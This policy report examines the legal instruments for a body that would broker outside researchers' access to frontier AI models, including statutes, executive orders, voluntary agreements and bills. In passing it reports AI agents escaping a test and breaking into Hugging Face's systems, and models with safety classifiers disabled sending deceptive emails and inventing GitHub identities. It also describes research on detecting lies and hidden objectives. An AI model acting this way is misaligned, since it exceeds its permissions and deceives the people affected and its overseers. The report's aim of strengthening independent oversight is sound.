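# Legal foundations for a frontier model access clearinghouse: statutes, budgets, licences, the EU AI Act and treaties

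## What is a model access clearinghouse, and what must the law give it?

A frontier model access clearinghouse, or access broker, is a body that would receive requests from outside researchers to study the most capable AI models, and would arrange the access or refuse it. An outside researcher works at a university, a nonprofit or a small firm and has a question about the model that the developer did not set. The developer is the company that trained the model and keeps it on its own servers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. As the intermediary, the clearinghouse would check who is asking and why, settle the terms, and be responsible for what goes wrong. No legislature has yet founded one, though bills, executive orders, EU rules and international arrangements each contain some of the powers it would need.

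*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) warned that developers who choose which researchers get access are likely to favour collaborators who serve their market interests. It proposed that a multistakeholder body mediate access instead, said this body could also decide how much access each researcher gets, and suggested the UK's then-new Frontier AI Taskforce for the role. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposed that developers hand the vetting of researchers to trusted third parties. This had a precedent in the University of Michigan, which has served as the intermediary for independent research on Meta's social media data. Both schemes need the developer's consent, and the 2024 paper acknowledged that some companies may not give it.

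Without a broker, researchers take what developers offer. *After the Award* (2026), a study of public access programs for academics, lists free seats, cloud credits, computing time and credits for the API, the interface through which software sends queries to a model. The researcher's university must still authorise the planned work, a step the study calls the "authorization gap". For non-public access, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers typically use bespoke contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) says that independent evaluation now depends on the goodwill of a few companies.

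### How deep access can go

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds little consensus on how outsiders should assess a model, and identifies the depth of their access as a central difficulty. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three depths. With black-box access, the researcher sends queries and reads the answers, and sometimes the model's written reasoning. With grey-box access, the researcher also sees some of the model's internals, such as the probability of each possible next word or some of the activations (the intermediate numbers a network computes on its way to an answer). They can also train the model further on their own data. With white-box access, the researcher can read and alter all the activations and retrain the model toward any goal they specify.

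A model's weights are the billions of learned numbers that make it up. Anyone who copies them has the model, but a researcher can examine them without taking a copy, through an interface to the developer's servers or in a room at the developer's offices.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much each deeper level of access to a model helps an auditor. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors, then varied the auditor's size, the number of queries it could make and how much of the target model it could see.

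Queries were enough to measure unfair treatment. The auditor had to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups, which depends only on the model's outputs. The test used 1,650 small classifiers built for the purpose. With a reasonably large auditor, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a gap that runs from 0 to 1, while access to the model's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

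Access to hidden layers helped auditors detect lies by four open language models of 24 to 72 billion parameters. On a scale from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect separation of lies from honest replies), an auditor with 3,000 transcripts but no hidden layers scored 0.90 on average. One with only 100 transcripts and a single hidden layer scored 0.92, and one with both the 3,000 transcripts and the layer scored 0.98. However, these auditors had trained on the same type of lie they were tested on. On new types, the average fell from 0.99 to 0.67 even with full access and the most data, so it's unclear how much access to hidden layers would help an auditor detect deception in practice.

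Goyal and colleagues cite an earlier auditing game as an example of a study that needs a model's weights. In that game, a team with the weights and training data uncovered a hidden objective, while a team limited to the API did not. One game is weak evidence, and the experiments Goyal and colleagues ran themselves did not include access to the weights. The game is still the clearest case for the deepest kind of access, because the API team had no way to see what it was missing.

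Their remaining experiment tested whether an auditor could detect a developer cheating by answering a query with the model's response to some other input. An auditor who saw only the final prediction did no better than chance, however many queries or however much computing power it had. Detection improved as the auditor saw more of the inner layers. The targets were toy classifiers with five inputs, so the numbers won't carry over to a frontier model. But a broker that merely relays a frontier model's answers will still have to take the developer's word that they are real.

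Access depends on time and hardware as well as depth. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations, but outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had about a week, according to Charnock and colleagues. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a model that is available from one that people can use. Anyone may download Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, but running it locally took at least eight Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $200,000 at early-2025 prices, not including servers.

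### Why developers refuse, and what they grant instead

Some of the reasons for refusing are good. A researcher who sees word probabilities can use them to work out parts of a model's architecture, and one with gradients and activations may be able to reconstruct some of its parameters. Leaked details of how the safety filters fail would help an attacker. Evaluators who work for several companies can unintentionally carry know-how between them. Supervising visitors also takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think that safeguards from other industries, such as temporary accounts, escorts, nondisclosure agreements and logs of who opened what, can probably handle most of this. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) also raises the worry that outsiders might find improprieties that damage the company's reputation or expose it to lawsuits, but the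 public has much less reason to sympathise with this concern.

The access that developers do grant became clearer in the autumn of 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, spending six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers had seven pre-agreed questions, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact non-public information. In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed independent evaluators in their companies, and OpenAI's Sam Altman spoke of "employee-like access".

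The first contracts give less. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Under the terms described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the nonprofit gets six weeks with a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, and can read their raw reasoning. It may ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce keeps editorial control of its report, but OpenAI may request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish any results on internal-only models. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report. Transluce writes that this arrangement is not comparable to employee-like access.

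Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger team, six people for four months, with the right to explain the limits of their work publicly. But according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an OpenAI employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts the team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

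Control over publication has been the hardest point. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that evaluators keep full editorial control. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators publish because they feared trade secrets would reach rivals. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies dispute parts of this. Anthropic says it lets evaluators it already knows decide what to publish but keeps a right to sign off reports by new ones. OpenAI denies wanting to approve whole reports.

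These evaluators are among the best-connected in the field, and they were bargaining with companies that had just made public promises. A university team that no developer has heard of would presumably do worse.

### Six things the law may have to supply

A legal foundation can give a clearinghouse up to six things. The first is existence as a body with a name, duties, limits on its powers and someone in charge. A minister or agency head can set up an office by administrative decision, but a successor can close it the same way.

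A clearinghouse also needs money for more than the salaries of a few officials. If researchers are to work on weights under supervision, somebody has to pay for secure rooms and for machines that can run the model. Who pays also affects independence. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) studied twelve African evaluation projects and found that evaluators who designed their own tests, but did not control the computing power, funding and model access behind them, never achieved more than partial independence. They give little weight to credits from a company because the company can withdraw them.

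Compelled access is access that a developer must give by law or face a penalty or court order. None of the access described in the previous section was compelled, so OpenAI was free to grant or refuse each request from Transluce.

Onward access, the broker's right to let an outside researcher use what the broker has obtained, is easier to overlook. Inspectors already work on company premises under laws on nuclear power, banking and meat production, which Charnock and colleagues cite as models for embedded assessments of AI. But a power to inspect does not automatically include a power to bring outside researchers. Without onward access, a broker with strong powers of compulsion is only a government testing office. Even a researcher who is formally included may do little of the testing. Adan and colleagues describe a 2025 international exercise in which Kenya's AI safety institute wrote test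 tasks and translated data, while Singapore and the UK led the testing and no record shows Kenya running a model.

Confidentiality rules have to protect a developer's secrets from careless researchers, rival companies and freedom-of-information requests. They may also have to stop a regulator from using what the broker learned against the developer that supplied the information. It is difficult to do this without giving the developer a veto over unwelcome findings, because almost any finding about an unreleased model rests on non-public information.

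Finally, the law must provide remedies for when someone breaks the rules. A developer may stall or hand over a doctored version of the model, a researcher may leak, and the broker may show favouritism. Each breach needs a different response, and the options include fines, court orders, exclusion from future access and a right of appeal. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* outlined a small part of this, an independent appeals process for researchers whose accounts a company has suspended.

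### Which instruments can bind a company

Governments can set up a model access clearinghouse in several ways, which differ most in whether they can bind a company that does not want to cooperate.

| Instrument | What it is | Does it bind a private developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | A law that a legislature passes | Yes, within constitutional limits |
| Spending law | A legislature's permission for agencies to spend money, often with conditions | Seldom; it mainly binds agencies, and companies that take the money on its conditions |
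| Regulation | Detailed rules that an agency writes under a power from a statute | Yes, as far as that statute reaches |
| Executive order | A president's instruction to government agencies | Not by itself; it has to draw on powers that the constitution or a statute already gives the president |
| Contract | An agreement that a court can enforce | Yes, if the developer has signed it |
| Memorandum of understanding (MOU) | A written record of what each side intends to do | Often not, even after signing |
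| Treaty | An agreement between states | Usually only through a domestic law that carries it out |

The EU AI Act is formally a "regulation", but it binds companies directly and counts as a statute in this table. The European Commission's delegated and implementing acts, which fill in the details of EU laws, are closer to what Americans mean by regulations.

Only a statute, or a regulation made under one, can compel a developer that refuses access and has signed no agreement. The other instruments still matter, because a statute without a budget creates an office with no staff, and a contract can hold a company to a promise it made when it was more cooperative. A workable clearinghouse would probably rely on several instruments together, such as a founding statute, a yearly appropriation and a standard contract for each visiting researcher.

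Hardly any current proposals are designed for such a broker. The EU's code of practice calls for independent external evaluators. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance, and some US bills would license private verification bodies for similar work. Other schemes give government testers access. Auditors and testers check a company against a standard or a list of dangers, and they answer to the company that hired them or to the state. Academics, by contrast, choose their own questions, answer mainly to other academics, and expect to publish. A law that admits auditors may therefore include things a broker could use, such as secure rooms or redaction rules, but whether it can also admit researchers must be argued separately for each law.

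The word "clearinghouse" does not settle the definition either. The White House's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, uses it for a body that coordinates the search for software vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches, which is unrelated to researchers' access to models.

### The test case

Suppose a university team wants to examine the weights of an unreleased model and publish its findings, but the developer refuses. Can the broker use the legal instrument in question to get the team access anyway? If so, may the team publish what it finds?

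## What can a broker do with voluntary agreements and executive orders?

A broker could start without waiting for legislation, using agreements with willing developers and an executive order that directs government agencies to work on access. Both are quick. President Trump's order of June 2, 2026 gave agencies 60 days to design a scheme for early access to frontier models, and they met the deadline.

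An executive order can set up an office inside a department, set deadlines and decide which agency leads, if the agencies already have the legal powers and the money. It cannot by itself impose a new duty on a private company. The Supreme Court made this clear in 1952, when it blocked President Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills during the Korean War because neither the Constitution nor any act of Congress gave him that power.

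President Biden's 2023 order on AI used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for directing industry in emergencies, to make developers report on tests of their models. But the next president can undo such an order. Trump revoked Biden's on January 20, 2025, the day he took office (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

### The order of June 2, step by step

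Executive Order 14409 is mainly about cyberattacks, and its third section deals with models before their release. The first step is classified testing of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the federal agency for civilian cyber defence, share this work. They also set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and the NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies.

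Whether the rest of the order applies to a model therefore depends on how well the model can hack. A model that deceived its users expertly but hacked poorly would not qualify, though outside researchers might badly want to study it. The third section mentions researchers only once, where it says agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". This lets some researchers see test results but doesn't give them access to the model.

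The next step is a voluntary framework under which a developer may ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered. The developer may also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and may work with the government to select those partners. They get the model early to strengthen the cyber defences of critical infrastructure such as power and water systems.

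The 30 days were a compromise. An earlier draft allowed up to 90, and some industry officials had wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. Thirty calendar days contain about 21 working days, close to the 20 that the EU's code of practice describes as appropriate for most evaluations. But the 30 days are for government access, and a university could get access only afterwards, if it counted as a trusted partner.

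The order also promises developers confidentiality, cybersecurity, protection against insider threats, protection of intellectual property, and limits on use and disclosure. These safeguards make it easier for a company to agree, but they also hinder a research broker, because a government that has accepted limits on use and disclosure may be unable to give anyone else access to the model.

Finally, a clause states that nothing in the third section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for AI models. The clause applies only to that section and leaves the government's other legal powers untouched. Ten days later the Commerce Department used one of them, export controls, to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

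Two of the general provisions at the end of the order matter as much to a broker. Agencies must carry out the order with money Congress has already appropriated, and the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government. So a researcher whom the agencies ignored could not sue under the order, nor could a developer that thought the agencies had treated a rival better.

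### The unpublished framework

On August 4, officials presented the finished framework at the White House to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. According to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, those present agreed to it, but the administration does not plan to publish it. Outsiders know about it mostly from people who attended or heard briefings.

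According to accounts in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but it does not define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". It leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. During the review, the model is kept in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who opens it and limits on employees' access. Officials from several agencies share the review and encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible.

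That last preference suits a government that wants to know what is about to reach the public, but it would not work well for many researchers. Someone studying when a model developed a dangerous behaviour during training needs the earlier versions as well as the final one.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, filed a freedom-of-information request for the text in August and sued on September 1. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, sets out the nonprofit's complaint that the executive branch now chooses who gets the models without oversight from Congress or the public. The government handed over 132 pages in September. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, judged that they revealed the framework only "very partly".

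Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four categories, including the framework, the documents identifying trusted partners and the records on legal authority. On October 30 the government refused the entire request, despite a September agreement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

The government withheld the framework partly on national security grounds. This is a little surprising because, as Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) pointed out, the order classifies the benchmarking and the threshold but not the framework. The only record the government cited for legal authority was a May draft of the order, which it also withheld.

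### Is choosing trusted partners already brokering?

In such a lawsuit the government has to list the records it is withholding, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes that list. Of the 30 records, 28 are messages to AI developers, nearly all emails, that identify partners the government has cleared for access to a covered model before its release. They are dated from June 25 to September 17, so officials were clearing partners five weeks before the framework was finished.

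OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 made part of the same process public. On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI released the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The administration approved a broad launch in July.

This is basic brokering, in which somebody outside the company checks a list of candidates and those who pass get a model that others can't have. It shows that the government can vet outsiders within weeks and that developers will act on the result, both of which a research clearinghouse would need.

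But this way of choosing partners doesn't suit research. The government says it keeps the partners' names secret because they come from confidential customer lists that companies submitted. If so, a developer proposes its own customers and the government approves them. A university team that isn't a customer, or that the developer dislikes, has no obvious way onto the list. Clearance also doesn't imply any particular depth of access. For example, a bank that wants to find vulnerabilities in its own software has little need to see a model's weights.

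The government may also ask partners to disclose sensitive information and agree to continuing collaboration, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, a law firm's briefing. A bank might accept those terms in return for early warning, but they would be a real drawback for an academic who wants to criticise the government's testing.

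The selection also has no public criteria and no known appeal process. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* gives a hypothetical example in which the government secretly approves the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leaves out its Democratic counterpart. The think tank is a critic of this administration and offers no evidence that anything like this has happened. The example still shows why a broker needs published rules under any president.

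A president could improve on this without Congress by amending the order to make independent researchers a category of trusted partner, require agencies to publish the criteria, and give rejected applicants a review inside the agency. These changes would only instruct officials, so the developer would still have to agree to each researcher.

### CAISI's agreements with developers

The obvious home for such a scheme is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The government has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but the older name is still more familiar. Its 2025 mandate includes voluntary agreements with private AI developers "and evaluators", according to SSTI, a nonprofit that follows innovation policy. NIST's *Center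 for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* also lists collaborative research among the office's purposes. So CAISI could probably sign agreements with both a developer and a university without any new law.

The office's best-known agreements so far are with developers. In August 2024 the office, then called the US AI Safety Institute, announced memoranda of understanding (MOUs) with Anthropic and OpenAI that provided for access to each company's major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service observes that the MOUs did not provide for public transparency about the testing or include every frontier developer. "Access to major new models" also does not specify how deeply testers could examine the models or whether anyone else could be given access.

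Whether a memorandum of understanding (MOU) binds a company depends more on its wording than its title. An American court will generally enforce a document as a contract if both sides meant to be bound, the terms are definite enough to apply and each side gives something in return. Many MOUs deliberately fail the first condition by disclaiming any legal obligation. If the developer then withholds a model, the agency can complain or publicise the refusal, but it cannot sue to enforce the MOU.

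Even a binding agreement would be of limited help. The usual remedy for a broken contract is money, and an agency denied the chance to test a model would have little financial loss to claim. It would want a court to order access, which courts are more reluctant to do than to award damages. By the time a court ruled, the model would probably be on sale or obsolete. An outside researcher would be in a weaker position than the agency, because someone who is not a party to a contract can rarely enforce it.

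Federal officials commit a crime if they disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority, whatever the MOU provides. A voluntary agreement can therefore leave the developer free to withdraw while officials remain bound by criminal law to protect its trade secrets.

NIST can use a firmer instrument, the cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), which Congress created in the 1980s so that federal laboratories could work with companies. The laboratory may contribute staff, equipment and facilities, but not money. NIST used CRADAs for the AI safety consortium it launched in 2024 with more than 200 organisations.

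A broker could do more with a CRADA than with a bare MOU, though both require the developer's agreement. In a CRADA, the parties can specify which models are covered, how deep the access goes, which outside researchers get it, and how much notice a developer must give before leaving. The drawback is that the statute protects the company's confidential information and allows the laboratory to keep some of the joint results confidential for up to five years, so the team would need a publication clause before it started.

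CAISI's own position is shaky. In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. In November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) carried a report that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to answer informally to one of its offices. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which carried the same reporting, described CAISI as having no permanent leader and said it had stopped publishing its research.

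None of this required a change in statute, and a broker housed at CAISI would face the same risk. Bills to establish CAISI in statute would address part of the problem.

### What Britain gets by asking

The British government created the AI Security Institute from the Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023. It did so within a department, without an act of Parliament, and the institute too relies on consent. In 2025 the government published memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. In June 2026, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues) described the institute's testing as "currently voluntary", though more institutionalised than the American framework.

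The institute has no more power than CAISI, but it has obtained access that ordinary customers don't get. In cybersecurity tests in July 2026, it ran Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with key safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests and answers) turned off. Nolan reported that the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including sending deceptive emails and inventing identities on the software platform GitHub.

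The institute published these results itself. It had also published findings on the first Mythos model, which Anthropic had given only to selected organisations. Voluntary access can therefore be fairly deep, and it need not be secret. The July tests also give developers good reason for caution, because if an experienced government team can lose control of a test, a company will worry that a university laboratory could too.

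But the access is fragile. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, reports that at some point before October the Trump administration asked American developers not to share new models with the institute before release, then reversed itself. If British law had required the access, the companies would have had to weigh a legal duty against that request. That a request from Washington could threaten the arrangement suggests it was still voluntary in late 2026.

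### Can consent be enough?

In May 2026, four weeks before the order, Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier argued in *Kicking the Tires* that it could be, at least for the government's own testing. They first asked whether the president could force developers to submit models for vetting, and quickly dismissed two possible bases, the Communications Act of 1934 and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, because a court would probably reject stretching either law that far.

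The Defense Production Act deserves closer attention because Biden used it. Title I lets the president make companies accept and prioritise contracts needed for national defence. Title III offers incentives, such as loan guarantees, for producing critical goods. Title VII lets the government gather information, including by inspecting a company's books and records, usually to find weak points in supply chains. Ball and Frazier think none of these comfortably covers an order to hand over a model. They seem right, because inspecting records is very different from running experiments on a company's main product.

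One proposal would combine voluntary testing with existing powers. Developers would let CAISI test a model for two or three weeks before release. If CAISI found a serious cyber threat, it would tell CISA, whose director could then decide that a "specific significant incident" was likely to occur imminently. That decision would make an existing fund available to help hospitals, local governments and others find and fix their weaknesses.

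The legal trigger may be the weakest part of this plan. Ball and Frazier make a good case that releasing a powerful hacking model could cause significant harm, but the law also requires a specific, imminent incident, and a model's general ability to hack may not qualify. Even if it did, the fund pays for cyber defence, so a research broker would need other funding.

Ball and Frazier admit that the biggest "if" is whether developers would agree. They imagine a company that releases a capable hacking model days before an election without having it tested, and then takes the blame for every problem at the polls. A short test would help protect the company from that blame with little effort, and it might also help prevent a mandatory system.

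These are good reasons for a company to give the government access, but they hardly apply to a university team. Newspapers won't blame a company for a disaster because it refused to let an academic study its weights, but a critical paper could drive away customers. The threat of a mandatory system is also weaker than it looks if, as Ball and Frazier argue, the president has no power to impose one.

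The record since June doesn't settle the matter, because it is hard to tell how voluntary the cooperation was. Levi and colleagues note that the order doesn't penalise companies for staying out, but that those that do may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) goes further, arguing that the order really set up an involuntary approval system, and cites the treatment of Anthropic and OpenAI in June. If that is right, the developers' cooperation is evidence of what pressure can achieve, and the government used that pressure to control releases, which did nothing for independent researchers.

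Even companies that have agreed to provide access may withdraw it. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reported that when OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6, it said this kind of government access process should not become the long-term default. A broker whose research projects last a year or two needs access that will continue if the company changes its mind or the government changes.

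The newest promises have a similar weakness. In December, six companies agreed with the White House to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported that the pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. Because the companies hire the auditors, the agreement doesn't give access to researchers whose questions the companies don't welcome.

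A voluntary broker could still help where developers hold back because vetting strangers and negotiating a contract with each of them is a nuisance. It could remove most of that work with one application form, one background check and one standard contract. It could also publish how many requests each company refuses. A broker would probably be most useful for studies that need more queries to released models or some view of their internals. It would be least useful for access to unreleased models and to weights, where developers object to the access itself.

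A broker that relies on voluntary agreements and executive orders should put its effort into contracts. An MOU can record that a company supports independent research, but a research team needs a signed agreement that names the model, the depth of access, the dates and the right to publish. The broker has the most leverage just before that agreement is signed, when the company has made a public promise but has not yet settled the terms.

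### The university team's request

In the test case, the team wants the weights of an unreleased model and the developer refuses. A broker with only executive orders and voluntary agreements cannot get the team access, because Order 14409 gives the broker no power over the developer and CAISI's MOUs provide access for CAISI, not for the team.

Even if the developer had already shown the model to the government under the framework, the team would still lack access, because the order gives researchers no right to use the government's access and promises the developer limits on use and disclosure. If the developer later agreed to give the team access, the team could publish whatever its contract allowed, so it should settle the publication clause before it sees the weights.

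## What would a founding statute and its budget add?

A president can set up a model access broker but cannot make it permanent or give it new power over developers, both of which Congress can do. The main bill to put CAISI into law would secure it for only five years and give it no new power over developers.

That bill is the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), or H.R. 9363. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in the U.S. House on June 18, 2026, with co-sponsors from both parties. They wanted a government center that tests AI and helps write voluntary standards. The bill doesn't mention a research broker, but it has answers to many of the questions a broker's founders would face, such as where to house the broker, whom it can sign agreements with and how much it may spend.

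### What the charter contains

The Commerce Secretary would have 60 days to establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation inside NIST, and three months to appoint its director. Within 180 days of the bill's enactment, the director would have to define a "covered frontier system", the term for the models that the center's agreements would cover. The definition would have to identify capabilities, but the bill doesn't restrict which ones. June's executive order applies only to models that are good at hacking, so the bill could cover more models.

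The center would evaluate American and foreign models, look for security flaws, compare AI progress in the United States with that of its adversaries, and support NIST's work on standards. It would make voluntary agreements with companies for classified and unclassified evaluations of risks to national or economic security. Classified work requires a security clearance, which few academics have, and the results stay secret. A research broker would therefore want mostly unclassified projects, but the bill leaves that choice to officials.

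The bill denies the director any regulatory, rulemaking or enforcement authority, so the center couldn't fine a developer that cancelled an agreement or write a rule requiring access. It would have to report to Congress every year on its budget, goals and staffing gaps, but not on which developers had turned it down.

The Secretary could hire as many ordinary staff as necessary, but could appoint only 15 experts outside the normal civil service rules on hiring and pay. These experts could earn up to the vice president's salary, which was about $290,000 in 2025. Fifteen might be enough to test the major American models. They would be stretched if they also had to judge research proposals and supervise visitors, although ordinary staff could do some of that work.

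Finally, the section that creates the center would expire five years after enactment. This gives Congress a date to review the center, but it's awkward for a broker. A developer negotiating a two-year research project in the fourth year could reasonably ask who would be responsible for it once the broker no longer existed.

### Does "evaluate" let outside researchers in?

The most promising part of the bill for researchers is that it covers organisations that evaluate frontier models as well as those that develop them. The bill requires the director to set up a process for voluntary agreements with "covered entities", which it defines as entities with "a demonstrated ability to develop or evaluate" a covered frontier system. OpenAI would qualify as a developer. METR and Apollo Research should qualify as evaluators, and so should a university laboratory with a record of testing such models.

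Under a founding statute, the center could sign agreements with outside researchers. CAISI can probably do this already, because its 2025 mandate covers agreements with evaluators. But a new Commerce Secretary could rewrite that mandate, while only Congress could change the statute.

But an agreement with the center doesn't give a researcher access to a model. Suppose a developer has agreed to let the center's staff test a model, and the center has a separate agreement with a university team. The bill doesn't extend the developer's consent to the team. The three parties could sign a single agreement that names the researchers, since the bill doesn't forbid it, but the team's access would still depend on the developer signing, as it does now.

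The agreements also have a narrow purpose. Studying whether a model can help make a biological weapon clearly concerns national security, but studying whether it gives worse medical advice to poorer patients does not. The director may take other actions that the center's work requires, and that work includes keeping the United States ahead in AI research. A sympathetic director could therefore probably stretch the mandate, but another could refuse any project outside national and economic security.

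The words "demonstrated ability" could also shut out newcomers, since a team often needs access to a frontier model before it can show that it knows how to evaluate one. But the bill admits a "consortium of entities", so a new university group could apply with an experienced evaluator.

The clause most likely means that evaluators would help with the center's own tests. That would suit a contractor, but academics want to choose their own questions, and the bill gives them no right to propose any. Its secrecy clause would also restrict what they could publish without the developer's consent.

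The House Science Committee adopted a substitute text that, by its own description, made conforming and technical changes. The committee then added three topics to the center's work: standards for AI agents, trends in AI systems that do AI research autonomously, and research on explainability and interpretability. The third topic could help a broker, because interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model and often need its activations or weights. The center's mandate would therefore give it a reason to ask developers for deeper access, although they could still refuse.

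U.S. Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell and two colleagues introduced a rival charter in February, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*. It appears better for academics. It would create a consortium of universities, companies, federal laboratories and civil society groups, which NIST's director would have to consult at least every quarter. It would also set up testbeds (facilities for repeatable tests of AI systems) and a programme for companies to volunteer their models for testing. One stated aim is to encourage a "third-party ecosystem".

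However, the U.S. Senate bill allows only the company and the center to access the company's confidential content, and it lets the company decide what is confidential. An academic in the consortium could advise on how to test a model but couldn't use the center's access to it. A willing developer could still give the academic access directly, but the center wouldn't be brokering it. The House bill doesn't address onward access, which is better than explicitly limiting it.

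### How much protection does a statute give?

The House Science Committee approved H.R. 9363 by 29 votes to 0, and the bill tracker Modern Action lists that vote as the latest action. The bill has had no recorded vote on the House floor, and it will expire unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

A similar bill has already failed that way. Congress Docket's *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* shows that the committee reported an earlier charter for an AI center two days after its introduction in September 2024, but it shows no later floor vote. A unanimous committee vote is therefore weak evidence that a charter will become law. Obernolte has also put CAISI's charter into a much larger draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which is more contentious because it would override some state AI laws. His FRONTIER Act would regulate frontier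 developers directly, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

Another Commerce Department office shows roughly how much protection a charter would provide if it passed. President Nixon created what is now the Minority Business Development Agency by executive order in 1969, and Congress put it into law in 2021. In March 2025 President Trump ordered officials to reduce it to the minimum the law required. Twenty-one states sued, and in May a federal judge in Rhode Island blocked the dismantling, partly because the agency could no longer carry out duties Congress had assigned to it.

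The statute gave the states something to enforce in court, but it didn't protect the agency from attempts to close it. Congress gave the agency $50 million for 2026, and the administration requested only $3.5 million for 2027, to pay for closing it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies* (2026).

This suggests that a broker's charter should contain duties specific enough for a judge to check. A court can tell whether an office has accepted applications and answered them within 60 days much more easily than it can tell whether the office has "supported" independent research. H.R. 9363 has one fairly specific duty, to establish the process for voluntary agreements, but it sets no deadlines for individual applications and gives applicants no appeal.

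The bill would fix the center's location inside NIST, so the White House couldn't simply absorb it. But the bill wouldn't stop the administration from reassigning the center's officials, as it reportedly planned to do with three senior members of CAISI.

### A law written for researchers

Researchers who study social media have faced similar refusals. To help them, Senator Chris Coons and colleagues from both parties introduced the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act in 2022 and again in 2023, but it didn't pass either time.

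A researcher at a university or nonprofit would send a proposal to the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of basic research outside medicine. If the NSF approved the project, the platform would have to provide the necessary data, subject to privacy and security safeguards. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, could act against a platform that refused. Under an early draft from 2021, such a platform could also have lost its legal immunity for what users post.

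This bill combines the two functions that a compulsory access broker needs. Vetting protects the company from frivolous or hostile requests, and the legal duty ensures that researchers who pass the vetting get the data. H.R. 9363 involves a little vetting, since somebody must decide who has "demonstrated ability", but it imposes no such duty.

The platform bill also has one agency judge proposals and another deal with refusals, and an AI version should probably do the same. NIST or the NSF could judge the proposals. NIST relies on companies' goodwill for most of its work and would be reluctant to punish them, so another agency could deal with refusals.

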